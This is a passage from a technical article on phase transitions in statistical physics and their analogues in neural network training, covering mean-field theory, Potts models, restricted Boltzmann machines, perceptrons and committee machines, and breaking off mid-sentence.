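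Someone with measurements near the threshold could still use the exponents to estimate where it lies. In the Curie-Weiss model, the inverse susceptibility 1/χ falls linearly to zero as the temperature drops to Tc. If 1/χ is 1 at T = 2 and 0.5 at T = 1.5, that puts the transition at T = 1. For a three-dimensional magnet, one would plot χ^(−1/1.237) instead. A similar forecast for a capability would require knowing, before the capability appeared, what to measure as its susceptibility and which universality class it belonged to.

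### The Ginzburg criterion

Mean-field theory should work when fluctuations around the average are small. Arkady Levanyuk turned this condition into a test in 1959, and Vitaly Ginzburg reformulated it a year later. *Fisher's scaling relation above the upper critical dimension* (2014) gives a version of the test that is only a few lines long.

Consider a region one correlation length ξ across, with volume ξ^d. Up to constant factors, the variance of its average magnetization is χ/ξ^d. For mean-field theory to be consistent, this must be much smaller than the square of the magnetization itself:

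χ/ξ^d ≪ m²

Near Tc, the left side varies as t^(dν − γ) and the right side as t^(2β). The inequality survives as t goes to zero only if the power on the left is larger, which requires

d > (2β + γ)/ν

With the mean-field exponents, the right side is (1 + 1)/(1/2) = 4, the upper critical dimension. Above four dimensions, fluctuations do not change the exponents. In three dimensions, the ratio of fluctuations to m² grows as t^(−1/2), so moving a hundred times closer to Tc makes it ten times larger. In exactly four dimensions, the mean-field power laws have logarithmic corrections.

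The upper critical dimension of four is specific to this kind of transition. At a tricritical point, the order parameter grows as a fourth root (β = 1/4), and the same formula gives three. *Theory of the β-Relaxation Beyond Mode-Coupling Theory* (2025) finds an upper critical dimension of eight for the dynamical glass transition, where a cooling liquid's motion slows drastically.

Below four dimensions, mean-field theory may still be accurate until the system is very close to Tc. Hohenberg and Krekhov show that the region where it fails shrinks as the range of the interaction grows. A network whose units each interact with many others, but not all of them, could therefore show mean-field exponents over most of an experiment and different ones close to the threshold. The estimate of where mean-field theory starts to fail is good only to an order of magnitude, according to *An Introduction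 to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019).

Kenna and Berche argue that in d dimensions, with d above four, the correlation length of a finite system L units across grows as L^(d/4), faster than L. The width of the transition should therefore shrink as L^(−d/2), or N^(−1/2) for N units, as in the Curie-Weiss model. The standard rule, L^(−1/ν), would give N^(−2/5) in five dimensions. A finite-size test based on the wrong rule could miss a real transition.

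Mean-field theory fails worse in one dimension, where it predicts order that does not exist. Reversing every unit beyond some point in a chain raises the energy by a fixed 2J, and a long chain has so many possible break points that breaks occur at any temperature above zero. Kadanoff also points out that the mean-field equation predicts a sharp transition in a small system, which he calls a "grave failure", since no finite Ising system has one. Finding a sharp threshold by solving such an equation for a network is therefore not evidence that a network of ordinary size has one.

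### Getting the order of the transition wrong

Mean-field theory can also predict a jump where the real transition is continuous. The clearest case is the Potts model, which extends the Ising model from two possible states per unit to q and again gives neighbours a lower energy when they agree.

Take q = 3, connect every unit to every other, and give each agreeing pair an energy of −1/N. If a fraction (1 + 2m)/3 of the units are in one favoured state and (1 − m)/3 are in each of the others, the free energy per unit is, apart from a constant,

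f(m) = (T − 1/3)m² − (T/3)m³ + (T/2)m⁴ + …

The cubic term appears because favouring one of three states is not symmetric with avoiding it, and this term again produces a jump. With the full free energy, the share of units in the favoured state jumps from one third to two thirds at T = 0.361. Ostilli and Mukhamedov (2012), in *Three-state mean-field Potts model with first- and second-order phase transitions*, find that the jump still occurs when neighbours around a ring also favour agreement.

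On a square lattice, the three-state model has no such jump. Duminil-Copin, Vladas Sidoravicius and Vincent Tassion proved in *Continuity of the phase transition for planar random-cluster and Potts models* (2015) that the transition is continuous for two, three and four states. *Discontinuity of the phase transition for the planar random-cluster and Potts models* (2016) proves that it is discontinuous for more than four. Mean-field theory therefore predicts the wrong order of transition for three and four states, and the right order for two states and for five or more.

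Mean-field theory becomes more accurate in higher dimensions. Biskup and Chayes, in *Rigorous analysis of discontinuous phase transitions via mean-field bounds*, prove that for a broad group of lattice models, a jump predicted by mean-field theory really occurs if the dimension is high enough or the predicted jump is strong enough. Their result covers the three-state Potts model in sufficiently high dimensions. Physicists expect that model to jump in three dimensions as well, whereas the three-dimensional Ising transition is continuous. *The Ising model in our dimension and our times* (2022) credits the proof of continuity to Michael Aizenman, Duminil-Copin and Sidoravicius.

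Fluctuations can also turn a continuous transition into a jump. One example is a system of three or more two-dimensional Ising magnets on the same lattice, weakly coupled so that neighbours in one are more likely to agree where neighbours in the others agree. Each magnet alone has a continuous transition, and mean-field theory predicts the same for the coupled system. But the coupling grows with each round of blocking, and the result is a weak first-order transition. Physicists call such transitions fluctuation-driven.

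Frozen disorder can remove a jump. Suppose that each unit has its own small, fixed random field and that two phases are equally favourable overall. In d dimensions, the random fields in a patch L units across don't cancel exactly, so they favour one phase by an energy of order L^(d/2). The boundary of a patch in that phase adds energy of order L^(d − 1). In one dimension, the energy gained from the fields exceeds the boundary energy for large patches, so the system breaks into a mixture and the jump disappears. In three dimensions, the boundary energy is larger if the disorder is weak. Two dimensions are the borderline case because both energies grow as L.

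*Rounding of a first-order quantum phase transition to a strong-coupling critical point* (2012) credits Yoseph Imry and Michael Wortis with the heuristic argument that disorder rounds first-order transitions in low dimensions and can make them continuous. Aizenman and Jan Wehr later proved that disorder removes the jump in two dimensions or fewer. The random term can be arbitrarily weak, but it must act on the quantity that would otherwise jump (Aizenman 2009, *Rounding of First Order Transitions in Low-Dimensional Quantum Systems with Quenched Disorder*). *Quantitative disorder effects in low-dimensional spin systems* (2021) states that the theorem extends to four dimensions for some systems whose units can rotate continuously, because a gradual rotation lowers the energy of boundaries. Cardy (1998), in *Quenched Randomness at First-Order Transitions*, finds that in two dimensions randomness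 also makes fluctuation-driven first-order transitions continuous again.

### Are dense networks exempt?

These counterexamples all rely on spatial neighbourhoods, which a densely connected network may lack. If every unit interacts with every other, a patch has no small boundary. Turning half the units of a Curie-Weiss magnet against the rest raises the energy by an amount of order N, while weak random fields lower it by only about √N, so they can't smooth out a jump. Mean-field theory also correctly predicts a jump in the three-state Potts model when all units interact. Someone who models a dense network this way can therefore reasonably set aside the results for two-dimensional lattices.

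Basak and Mukherjee (2015) prove in *Universality of the mean-field for the Potts model* that the mean-field free energy per unit of Ising and Potts systems becomes exact as the number of units, n, grows, provided that the sum of the squared couplings grows more slowly than n. If each unit has k neighbours and each coupling is 1/k, that sum is n/k. The condition then holds whenever k grows without limit, even if each unit connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. It fails on any lattice of fixed dimension, where k stays constant.

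Dense connections do not guarantee that the mean-field formula holds if the couplings are large and random. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, every pair interacts with a random strength of typical size 1/√n, so the squares of the couplings sum to about n, and the free energy follows a more complicated formula due to Giorgio Parisi. The Hopfield model, a network that stores patterns in its couplings, meets the condition if it stores few patterns relative to its number of units, n, but not if the number of patterns grows in proportion to n.

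This limits what we can infer about ordinary neural networks, because their starting weights usually have the same 1/√n size. Treating those weights as Ising couplings would make the network a Sherrington-Kirkpatrick case, which a single average magnetization does not describe. Tamai and colleagues use a different mean-field theory, which averages over the random weights and tracks the size and correlation of signals from layer to layer. It is exact for their networks in the limit of infinite width.

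That limit keeps the number of layers fixed while their width grows. At the threshold, the mean-field description is reasonable only if the width is at least μ times the number of layers, where μ was about 0.66 in measurements of a tanh network. The largest GPT-3 model, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, would easily meet this condition, but the estimate applies to untrained, fully connected networks, and GPT-3 is a trained transformer.

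The exponents also depend on how units are connected. In convolutional networks, common in image recognition, a unit receives input only from nearby positions. Tamai and colleagues found that results for such networks with a finite number of channels (parallel sets of units at each position) fit directed percolation rather than the mean-field exponents. Directed percolation is a model of activity that spreads between neighbours and can die out. For these networks, β is about 0.28 with one-dimensional inputs and 0.58 with two-dimensional ones, compared with 1 in the fully connected case.

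In the infinite-width limit used in Tamai and colleagues' paper, training with squared error and a small learning rate changes each weight so little that the network's output follows a linear equation throughout. Because this equation is linear, it has no counterpart to the feedback in the Curie-Weiss model by which a small magnetization strengthens itself. A mean-field theory in which training produces new internal features therefore needs a different limit, in which the weights change enough to alter how the network responds to its inputs.

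## A transition of Ising type in the training of Boltzmann machines

The best evidence that a network can cross an Ising transition as it learns comes from restricted Boltzmann machines. These are generative models, so one trained on images produces new images of the same kind. Other models have long been better at generating images, but Béreux and colleagues, in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, count them among the most reliable tools for generating artificial human genomes. They suit physicists because a trained machine has the same mathematics as a magnet. In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024), Dimitrios Bachtis, Giulio Biroli, Aurélien Decelle and Beatriz Seoane calculated how training takes a simplified machine through the transition, then looked for the same behaviour in machines trained on real data.

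### Energy and training

The machine has Nᵥ visible units, which hold a data item such as the pixels of an image, and Nₕ hidden units. Each unit is 0 or 1. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and "restricted" means that there are no connections within a layer. If vᵢ is a visible unit and zₐ a hidden one, the energy is

E = −Σ vᵢWᵢₐzₐ − Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cₐzₐ

where W holds the weights and b and c are biases. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−E), as for a magnet at T = 1. To generate an image, a program draws all the hidden units at random given the visible ones, then all the visible units given the hidden ones, and repeats this many times.

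Training adjusts the parameters to make the training examples more probable. The gradient for one weight is

⟨vᵢzₐ⟩ over the data − ⟨vᵢzₐ⟩ over the machine's own samples

The first average is how often units i and a are on together when the visible layer holds a training example. The second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely. The weight between them grows if the first average is larger than the second, and stops changing when the two match. Computing the second average exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the smaller layer, so in practice programmers estimate it by sampling.

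Two older models help to explain what happens next. In a Hopfield network, each stored pattern is a list of +1s and −1s that has low energy. *Machine learning quantum states in the NISQ era* (2019) describes the network as a Boltzmann machine in the limit of zero temperature. With a single pattern ξ, its energy is that of the Mattis model:

E = −(1/2N)(Σ ξᵢvᵢ)²

Redefining the sign of every unit whose ξᵢ is −1 turns the Mattis model into the Curie-Weiss magnet. The Mattis model therefore has the same transition at T = 1, but below that temperature its units line up with ξ or −ξ.

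### How the weights cool the machine

The simplified machine has visible units of ±1, no biases and a single hidden unit with a Gaussian distribution of variance 1/N, where N is the number of visible units. Averaging over the hidden unit leaves a probability for the visible units proportional to

exp[(Σ wᵢvᵢ)²/2N]

This is a Mattis magnet with the weights as its pattern. Bachtis and colleagues train it on samples from another Mattis magnet, with pattern ξ and temperature T below 1, so the data form two clusters around ξ and −ξ. The magnetization m of the data satisfies m = tanh(m/T).

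At the start of training the weights are small, and the machine's samples have no overall order, like the spins in a hot magnet. The second term of the gradient is then negligible. The first term makes the component of the weights along ξ grow as exp(m²t), where t is training time in suitable units, and does not change any other component.

Let q be the mean squared weight. The susceptibility of the machine's samples grows as 1/(1 − q), so it diverges at q = 1 with the mean-field exponent γ = 1. Thus q acts as an inverse temperature, and training cools the machine by increasing q. Beyond q = 1, the samples separate continuously into two clusters. Training ends at q = 1/T with the weights aligned with ξ, so the machine has recovered both the pattern and the temperature of its data.

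For data at T = 0.8, m² is about 0.5 and q doubles every 0.7 units of time. As q rises from 1 to 1.01, the weights grow by only half a percent, but the equilibrium magnetization of the samples rises from 0 to 0.17. Steady exponential growth in the weights therefore makes the magnetization rise steeply just above q = 1, as it does in the Curie-Weiss magnet.

The loss hardly registers the event. From Landau's expansion, the loss per visible unit near the transition is

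ln 2 − qm²/2 + (3/4)(q − 1)²

with the last term present only when q exceeds 1. At q = 1.01 that term is 0.000075. The loss has neither a jump nor a corner as a function of q, only a change in curvature. So a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a true phase transition in what a model generates.

Weights that start at random have only a small component along ξ, which training must amplify before the transition occurs. The time this takes grows as the logarithm of N. Larger starting weights make the transition happen earlier.

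### Further directions follow in turn

Training goes through two transitions when the data contain two patterns that partly agree. Suppose ξ¹ and ξ² have an average overlap κ between 0 and 1, and the data form four clusters, centred on the two patterns and their negatives. The weights grow along the principal components of the data, which are the directions of greatest variation, rather than towards the patterns themselves. The first component is ξ¹ + ξ², what the patterns have in common, and the second is their difference.

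Growth is exponential along both directions, at rates proportional to 1 + κ and 1 − κ, and the data are also more strongly magnetized along the first. In a large machine with κ = 0.5, the second transition therefore takes more than three times as long to occur as the first. Between the two transitions, the machine generates samples in two broad groups. At the second transition, each group splits in two, giving all four clusters. More patterns typically produce a longer cascade of transitions.

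This built on work by Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2018), who found in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics* that the dominant directions of variation in the data drive early training. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (2020) adds that the starting weights should be small, or the machine may begin in a spin-glass phase, where random couplings freeze the units into disordered arrangements.

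*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) finds a similar sequence when one machine (the student) learns from examples generated by another (the teacher). At first, all the student's patterns converge on the features that the teacher's patterns share. In a second phase, the student's patterns become distinct, but each still overlaps equally with all of the teacher's patterns. The student tells the teacher's patterns apart only in a third phase. The amount of data needed for learning to begin does not depend on how many hidden units the student has.

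Ising models also serve as training data. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained networks to compress and reconstruct Ising configurations. They found that the networks learned magnetization before energy, which requires finer spatial detail. The critical point in such a study is a property of the data and does not show that training crosses a critical point.

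### Tests on digits, faces and genomes

A real machine has many hidden units, so Bachtis and colleagues break its weight matrix into singular values. Each singular value w measures how strongly one direction in the visible layer couples to one direction in the hidden layer. Early in training a single singular value dominates, and the machine again resembles a Mattis magnet. For units of 0 and 1, its inverse temperature is

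1/T = w²/16

so the transition should come at w = 4. The 16 appears because a unit that switches between 0 and 1 moves half as far as one that switches between −1 and +1, which makes each coupling a quarter as strong.

They trained machines on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and human genome data that record the presence or absence of mutations in 805 genes. To get several system sizes, they enlarged or shrank the images and merged neighbouring genes. At many points in training, they drew 1,000 samples from the machine, projected them onto each learned direction and calculated the susceptibility from the spread of the projections.

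| Dataset | Sizes tested | Visible units | Hidden units | Critical singular value | Expected growth of the susceptibility peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 5 | 196–3,136 | 250–4,000 | 4.45 | 4.0-fold |
| CelebA | 4 | 2,025–16,384 | 125–1,000 | 4 | 2.8-fold |
| Human genome | 3 | 201–805 | 25–100 | 5.25 | 2.0-fold |

Below the transition, the susceptibility should follow 4/(w_c² − w²), where w_c is the critical singular value. If w_c is 4, this gives 0.25 for independent units (w = 0), about 5 at w = 3.9 and about 50 at w = 3.99. The MNIST machines followed this curve more closely as their size increased, and Bachtis and colleagues adjusted only w_c to fit it.

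Bachtis and colleagues then applied finite-size scaling, taking N = √(NᵥNₕ) as the system size. After they rescaled the peak's height by √N and its width by 1/√N, as for the Curie-Weiss magnet, the measurements from all sizes fell on one curve near the transition for all three datasets, most closely for the largest machines. This is evidence against a crossover, strongest for MNIST, where the expected peak grows fourfold. The genome data cover only three sizes and a twofold range. The exponents were also set to their mean-field values instead of being fitted, so the collapse shows that those values work but not how poorly other values would fit.

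The critical singular values differ from 4 because the trained machines have biases. Bachtis and colleagues expected the biases to raise the threshold slightly without changing the exponents, but 5.25 corresponds to an inverse temperature 72% above the prediction. In *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Kwon, Qin and colleagues (2024) do a calculation that makes a shift of that size look reasonable. They set all the weights of a machine with n units in each layer to c/n and the biases to zero, which gives a single nonzero singular value, |c|. Rewriting the units as ±1 shows that these weights also act as a uniform field. When c is negative, the ordered states have one layer mostly on and the other mostly off. The field favours neither state, so the transition still occurs, but at |c| = 5.87 instead of 4. There is no transition for any positive c, because the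 field then favours one ordered state.

Later directions gave similar susceptibility curves, each rising as its singular value approached 4. Bachtis and colleagues say only that these transitions "may be" mean-field, and they report finite-size scaling only for the first transition. On the genome data, the machine's samples split into clusters one direction at a time, while the clusters in the data follow people's continental origin. The learned directions matched the principal components for a while, but then training found better ones, and the theory does not describe this later stage.

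### Slow sampling, and jumps in a field

Like magnets, these machines relax slowly near their critical point. The number of sampling steps they need to reach equilibrium grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the critical inverse temperature. The measured times followed this prediction. The slowdown damages training because the gradient depends on good samples, which take longest to produce near the critical point.

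Béreux and colleagues got around it by calculating the first few principal components in advance and fitting them with a separate optimization, so that ordinary training starts after the first transitions. This helped greatly with strongly clustered data, such as genomes or a set containing only the digits 0 and 1, but made little difference with CelebA or all ten digits. So although the usual training path passes through the critical point, a machine can acquire the same structure without doing so.

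The transitions along that path are continuous. To produce a jump, Bachtis and colleagues took a machine trained on CelebA that had passed the first transition and added a field along the direction it had learned. As they swept the field back and forth, the samples lagged behind it, staying in the old cluster before switching to the other. This produced a hysteresis loop like that of the mean-field magnet.

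Béreux and colleagues also explain why changing a trained machine's temperature tends to cause jumps. Training leaves the clusters in a delicate balance between energy and number of configurations. A slight change of temperature upsets this balance by an amount proportional to the number of units, and one cluster then dominates. In *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm*, Prat Pou, Romero and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature of an MNIST machine with 20 hidden units, few enough for exact calculation. They found transitions near 1/T = 1, the training temperature, and near 1/T = 1.5. A sampler started from random states missed the transition near 1/T = 1 and stayed in the wrong phase as the temperature fell. Such persistence is typical of a first-order transition, though they had exact results for only one machine size.

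### Generated samples are not abilities

This work makes nearly all the predictions that the claim "capabilities undergo phase transitions" leaves open. It names an order parameter and a control parameter, varies the system size separately, states the order of the transition and predicts the threshold to within about 30% of the singular value. No result for language models in the 2022 literature specifies nearly as much.

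However, it does so for a different claim. The order parameter, or magnetization, is the position of generated samples along a learned direction. It measures whether the machine's digits fall into distinct groups, not whether they are good digits, and the machine has no task at which to succeed or fail. Linking the transition to an ability would require showing that a score on some task depends on this magnetization.

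The control parameter is a singular value of the weights, which rises as a result of training and is not set directly. The smallest MNIST machine, with 196 visible units, went through the transition just as the largest did, and greater size only made it sharper. A graph of final performance against model size would therefore show nothing like the emergent abilities reported in 2022. The transition is more like a change in a single model's behaviour during training.

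Enlarging the system added pixels but no information. A 56 × 56 version of an MNIST digit has four times as many pixels as the original, but it shows the same digit in no more detail. Keeping the data's statistics fixed is right for finite-size scaling, but developers usually train larger language models on more varied text.

### Theory since 2024

*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues, 2026) solves a related model in which the units can take any real value as long as their squares add up to N. In this model, the leading direction of the weights aligns with the data before the samples condense along that direction, whereas the two events coincide in the simplified machine above. Between the two events, the weights contain the pattern but the samples look almost random, so someone judging the model by its output would conclude that it had learned nothing.

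They found a similar effect in models of protein sequences. With strong enough regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small, some learned directions were nearly absent from the generated sequences. Sampling at a lower temperature made them visible. Learning can therefore seem to begin at a different time depending on whether one measures the weights or the samples.

The solvable model also has a minimum sampling rate. If the program takes too few sampling steps per weight update, the samples never condense, even where the equilibrium theory predicts they should. Bachtis and colleagues had reported that the cascade on MNIST still appeared with 10 steps instead of 100, although the susceptibility signal often got worse. The two findings are compatible if 10 steps were still enough for MNIST. Tulinski and colleagues use physicists' methods without rigorous proof, assume that a few directions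 dominate the data, and claim only qualitative agreement with larger models.

In *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Xu, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2025) prove that when data contain a few hidden directions buried in noise, a restricted Boltzmann machine can begin to detect such a direction at the weakest signal for which any known efficient method works. The control parameter here is a property of the data, so a forecaster could in principle calculate the threshold before training.

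Even within this family of networks, a transition may be discontinuous. In *Statistical mechanics of unsupervised feature learning in a restricted Boltzmann machine*, Huang (2016) restricted each weight to one of two values and found signs of a discontinuous transition, along with a continuous one that depended on how strong the hidden feature was in the data. The signs of the discontinuous transition disappeared when he replaced the machine with an approximate Hopfield model.

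## Why the order of a learning transition depends on the network

The first transition in Bachtis and colleagues' Boltzmann machines is continuous, but this isn't true of neural networks in general. The same kind of mean-field calculation gives a jump for some networks, a kink in a continuous curve for others, and no transition for still others. The outcome can depend on the values a weight may take, the activation function, or the number of layers.

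Most of these calculations use a teacher-student model. One network, the teacher, uses fixed weights to label a set of random inputs. A second network, the student, trains on the labelled examples. Because the teacher's weights are known, physicists can calculate how far the student's answers differ from the teacher's.

Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, works through the simplest case, the perceptron. It has N inputs and N weights, and its output is the sign of the weighted sum of the inputs. A perceptron therefore answers +1 on one side of a plane through the space of inputs and −1 on the other. Two perceptrons disagree only about inputs that fall between their planes, so for random inputs the probability of disagreement is

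ε = arccos(R)/π

where R is the overlap between the two weight vectors, 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. This probability is the generalization error, the student's error rate on examples it has not seen. A student with R = 0 is guessing and has an error of 50%, while R = 0.9 gives about 14%.

The control parameter is the data ratio r, the number of training examples divided by the number of adjustable weights. Most papers write it as α. In the thermodynamic limit, both numbers grow without bound while r stays fixed.

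### Real-valued weights and weights of ±1

Suppose we pick a student at random from all the weight vectors that classify every training example correctly. A candidate with error ε gets one random example right with probability 1 − ε, and all rN of them right with probability (1 − ε)^(rN). If the number of candidates with error ε is exp(Ns(ε)) before training, the expected number left afterwards is

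exp(N[s(ε) + r ln(1 − ε)])

The first term in the brackets is an entropy, and the second is the penalty for errors on the training examples. When N is large, nearly all the remaining candidates have the error that maximizes the bracketed expression. Martin and Mahoney (2017) use this competition between the two terms in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* to compare two perceptrons that differ only in their permitted weights.

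With real-valued weights, the candidates cover the surface of a sphere. Apart from a constant, s(ε) = ln sin(πε), and the bracket is largest where

π cot(πε) = r/(1 − ε)

For large r, this gives ε ≈ 1/r. The entropy goes to minus infinity as ε goes to zero, because the fraction of the sphere that lies close to the teacher shrinks to zero. The student therefore never reaches an error of exactly zero, and it keeps improving smoothly as it gets more examples.

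Now let each weight be only +1 or −1, for the teacher as well as the student. A candidate with a fraction p of its weights wrong has R = 1 − 2p, and the entropy is

s = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At ε = 0 this entropy is zero instead of minus infinity, because exactly one candidate, the teacher, has no error. The whole bracket is also zero there. When r is small, the bracket has a positive maximum at a larger error, so wrong candidates vastly outnumber the teacher. More examples lower this maximum until it drops below zero at r of about 1.45. The expected number of wrong candidates is then less than one, and the error falls from about 26% to zero in a single step.

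The table shows the errors that this simple calculation gives.

| Data ratio r | Error, real-valued weights | Error, weights of ±1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 33% |
| 1.4 | 32% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0 |
| 5 | 16% | 0 |
| 10 | 9% | 0 |

The figure of 1.45 is too high because a few unusual training sets leave very many candidates and inflate the average. Averaging the logarithm of the number of candidates shows what happens with a typical training set. Physicists do this with the replica method, a technique from spin glass theory, and find the jump at r = 1.245. *Weight space structure and analysis using a finite replica number* (2009) identifies this value as the point where the entropy of the remaining candidates vanishes. Below it, exponentially many weight vectors fit the examples, and above it only the teacher's does. Mathematicians have since proved the replica prediction for the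 best achievable error in this model.

The last stretch of gradual learning disappears because even a student with just one wrong weight makes too many mistakes. If N = 10,000, its error is about 0.64%, so it would get about 79 of 12,450 examples wrong and has practically no chance of remaining a candidate. No imperfect student is closer to the teacher, whereas a student with real-valued weights can always be a little closer.

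Standard mathematical guarantees in machine learning would not reveal the jump, because they are upper bounds on the error that fall smoothly as the training set grows. Martin and Mahoney point out that the error itself need not be smooth even when its bound is. Measured learning curves also vary in shape. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) review evidence for power laws and exponentials, along with cases where more data makes performance worse, and conclude that no universal model exists.

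The jump also occurs when training is noisy. Kinzel describes a student whose weights flip at random, with flips that reduce the training error being more likely, like the spins of a magnet at temperature T. When the noise is strong, the student's behavior depends only on r/T. The equilibrium error jumps from about 30% to zero at r/T = 1.69, but a student in the high-error state can remain there until r/T = 2.08. Its error falls to about 19% by that point and then drops to zero.

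### Why this is not the magnet's transition

Physicists call this network the Ising perceptron because each weight has two possible values, like a spin. It has the same entropy as the Curie-Weiss magnet but a different energy. In the magnet, the energy −m²/2 has a finite slope at m = 1, while the entropy there is infinitely steep, so some spins point the wrong way at any temperature above zero. In the perceptron, the error near R = 1 is about √(2(1 − R))/π, which is also infinitely steep there and outweighs the entropy. Perfect agreement with the teacher is therefore at least a local optimum for any amount of data, and the student can jump to it from far away.

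The student begins to improve with the first few examples, so the overlap R is already about 0.7 when it jumps to 1 in the simple calculation. Negating the teacher's weights also changes the labels, so there is no symmetry between R and −R like the one between m and −m in the magnet. Because R doesn't grow from zero at the transition, there is no exponent β to compare with the magnet's, and the magnet's universality class doesn't apply.

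Even the magnet's own equation gives a jump after one change. A Hopfield network with a single stored pattern has the magnet's continuous transition. If the number of stored patterns grows in proportion to N, the other patterns disturb the field on each unit. Kinzel gives the resulting equation for the overlap m with one stored pattern:

m = average over z of tanh((m + cz)/T)

Here z is a random number drawn from a normal distribution, and c depends on how many patterns the network holds. The overlap now drops abruptly to zero as the temperature rises. At T = 0, it drops abruptly once the network holds more than about 0.14N patterns.

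### What an algorithm can find

Above r = 1.245, only one set of weights fits all the examples, but a program still has to find it. A perceptron with 100 weights of ±1 has about 10³⁰ candidates. *Learning by random walks in the weight space of the Ising perceptron* (2010) notes that this problem is NP-complete, whereas training a real-valued perceptron is easy. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a power of N. A local search, which changes a few weights at a time, tends to get stuck at candidates that fit most but not all of the examples.

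Typical cases can be easier to solve than the worst ones. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that solve the teacher-student problem when r is outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5. Below the window, many weight vectors fit the examples, and an algorithm needs to find only one. Above it, there are enough examples to guide the search to the teacher. Between 1.245 and 1.5, only the teacher's weights fit the examples, but these algorithms may fail to find them. *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* also warns that a search can miss the teacher's weights even when no others fit.

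An experimenter who trained such students on increasing amounts of data could therefore see the error drop at an r up to 20% above the equilibrium threshold. Where it drops would depend on the algorithm as well as the network and the data. Random labels, which a student can only memorize, produce a similar gap. The replica calculation predicts that ±1 weights can fit up to 0.83N random labels, while *Learning by random walks in the weight space of the Ising perceptron* reports that one message-passing algorithm reached about 0.7N.

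A small magnet near its critical point settles into equilibrium quickly enough for equilibrium theory to describe what we measure. A learning algorithm may never reach equilibrium. In that case, the equilibrium threshold is only the earliest point at which perfect learning is possible, and it can't be used to forecast when, or whether, the algorithm will achieve it.

### Specialization in committee machines

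The next case has real-valued weights throughout, and what changes is the activation function. A soft committee machine has N inputs and K hidden units, and adds up the outputs of the hidden units with equal weight:

output = (1/√K) Σ g(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the weighted sum of the inputs to unit k, and g is the activation function. The teacher has the same design, and its hidden units' weight vectors are at right angles to each other. The data ratio r is the number of examples divided by KN.

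With little data, every hidden unit in the student learns the same blend of all the teacher's units. With enough data, the units specialize, and each one aligns with a different unit of the teacher. If R is a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and S its overlap with any other, then Δ = R − S is an order parameter that is zero in the unspecialized state. Specialization breaks a symmetry, since any student unit could equally well pair with any teacher unit.

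Oostwal, Straat and Biehl calculated this transition for sigmoid and ReLU activation functions in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019). A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, while ReLU outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. They worked in the limit of strong training noise, where only r/T matters.

| Activation | Hidden units K | Transition | Threshold in r/T |
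| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | 2 | continuous | 23.7 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | jump | 46.6 |
| Sigmoid | very many | jump | 69.1 |
| ReLU | 2 | continuous | 6.1 |
| ReLU | 10 | continuous | 6.2 |
| ReLU | very many | continuous | 2π ≈ 6.28 |

The ReLU thresholds are lower partly because of how the two activation functions are scaled, so Oostwal and colleagues advise against comparing thresholds between them. The difference in the order of the transition doesn't depend on the scaling.

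Landau's expansion shows where this difference comes from. Write a for r/T and set the remaining overlaps to their best values. For very many hidden units, Oostwal and colleagues' formulas then give these free energies per weight, apart from constants:

sigmoid: f = Δ²/2 − (a/24π)Δ³ + …

ReLU: f = (1/2 − a/4π)Δ² + (1/4 − a/48π)Δ⁴ + …

In both cases, the entropy contributes Δ²/2, which favours the unspecialized state. ReLU is the sum of a straight line, x/2, and a symmetric V shape, |x|/2. The unspecialized state already reproduces the teacher's straight-line part, so specialization reduces the error only by fitting the V-shaped part. Because the V is symmetric, a slight alignment in either direction reduces the error in proportion to Δ². The coefficient of Δ² therefore changes sign at a = 2π, while the coefficient of Δ⁴ is still positive, so the transition is continuous, like the magnet's.

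The sigmoid is an odd function plus a constant, so its lowest-order nonlinear term is cubic, and a slight specialization Δ reduces the error only in proportion to Δ³. For any amount of data, the loss of entropy outweighs this reduction when Δ is small enough. The unspecialized state therefore stays locally stable, and Δ has to jump from 0 to about 0.75 for the student to specialize.

With two hidden units, swapping them changes the sign of Δ, so the free energy can't contain a cubic term in Δ. Even a sigmoid network therefore has a continuous transition, with a kink in the error. The two-state and three-state Potts models differ in the same way.

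Because the transition is a jump, a sigmoid network can get stuck in a poor state. With five hidden units, a specialized state first appears at r/T = 44.3 and becomes the equilibrium state at 46.6, but the unspecialized state lasts until 62.8, about 35% more data than at the equilibrium transition. A different poor state then replaces it, in which each hidden unit is aligned less with its own teacher unit than with the other teacher units. This state persists however much data there is.

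ReLU networks also have a second specialized state, with R negative, that performs almost as well as the first. One reversed unit can output max(0, −x), and the other units together can add the missing x, since max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x).

Oostwal and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with 50 inputs, four hidden units and moderate noise, and the error curves had the expected shapes. They started each run with a slight bias towards one of the competing states, because waiting for the network to reach both would have taken too long. The runs are therefore evidence that the states exist, but they don't show how often ordinary training would end up in each.

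### The ReLU transition at lower noise

Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, used the replica method to extend the ReLU result to any level of training noise. They assumed a very large number of hidden units that is still small compared with the number of inputs. In their solution, specialization begins at

r_c = 2πT + (π − 2)/2

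so less noise means that less data is needed, down to r of about 0.57 at zero noise.

Their Landau expansion has two order parameters. One is Δ, and the other, δ, measures the corresponding alignment between two students that train separately on the same examples:

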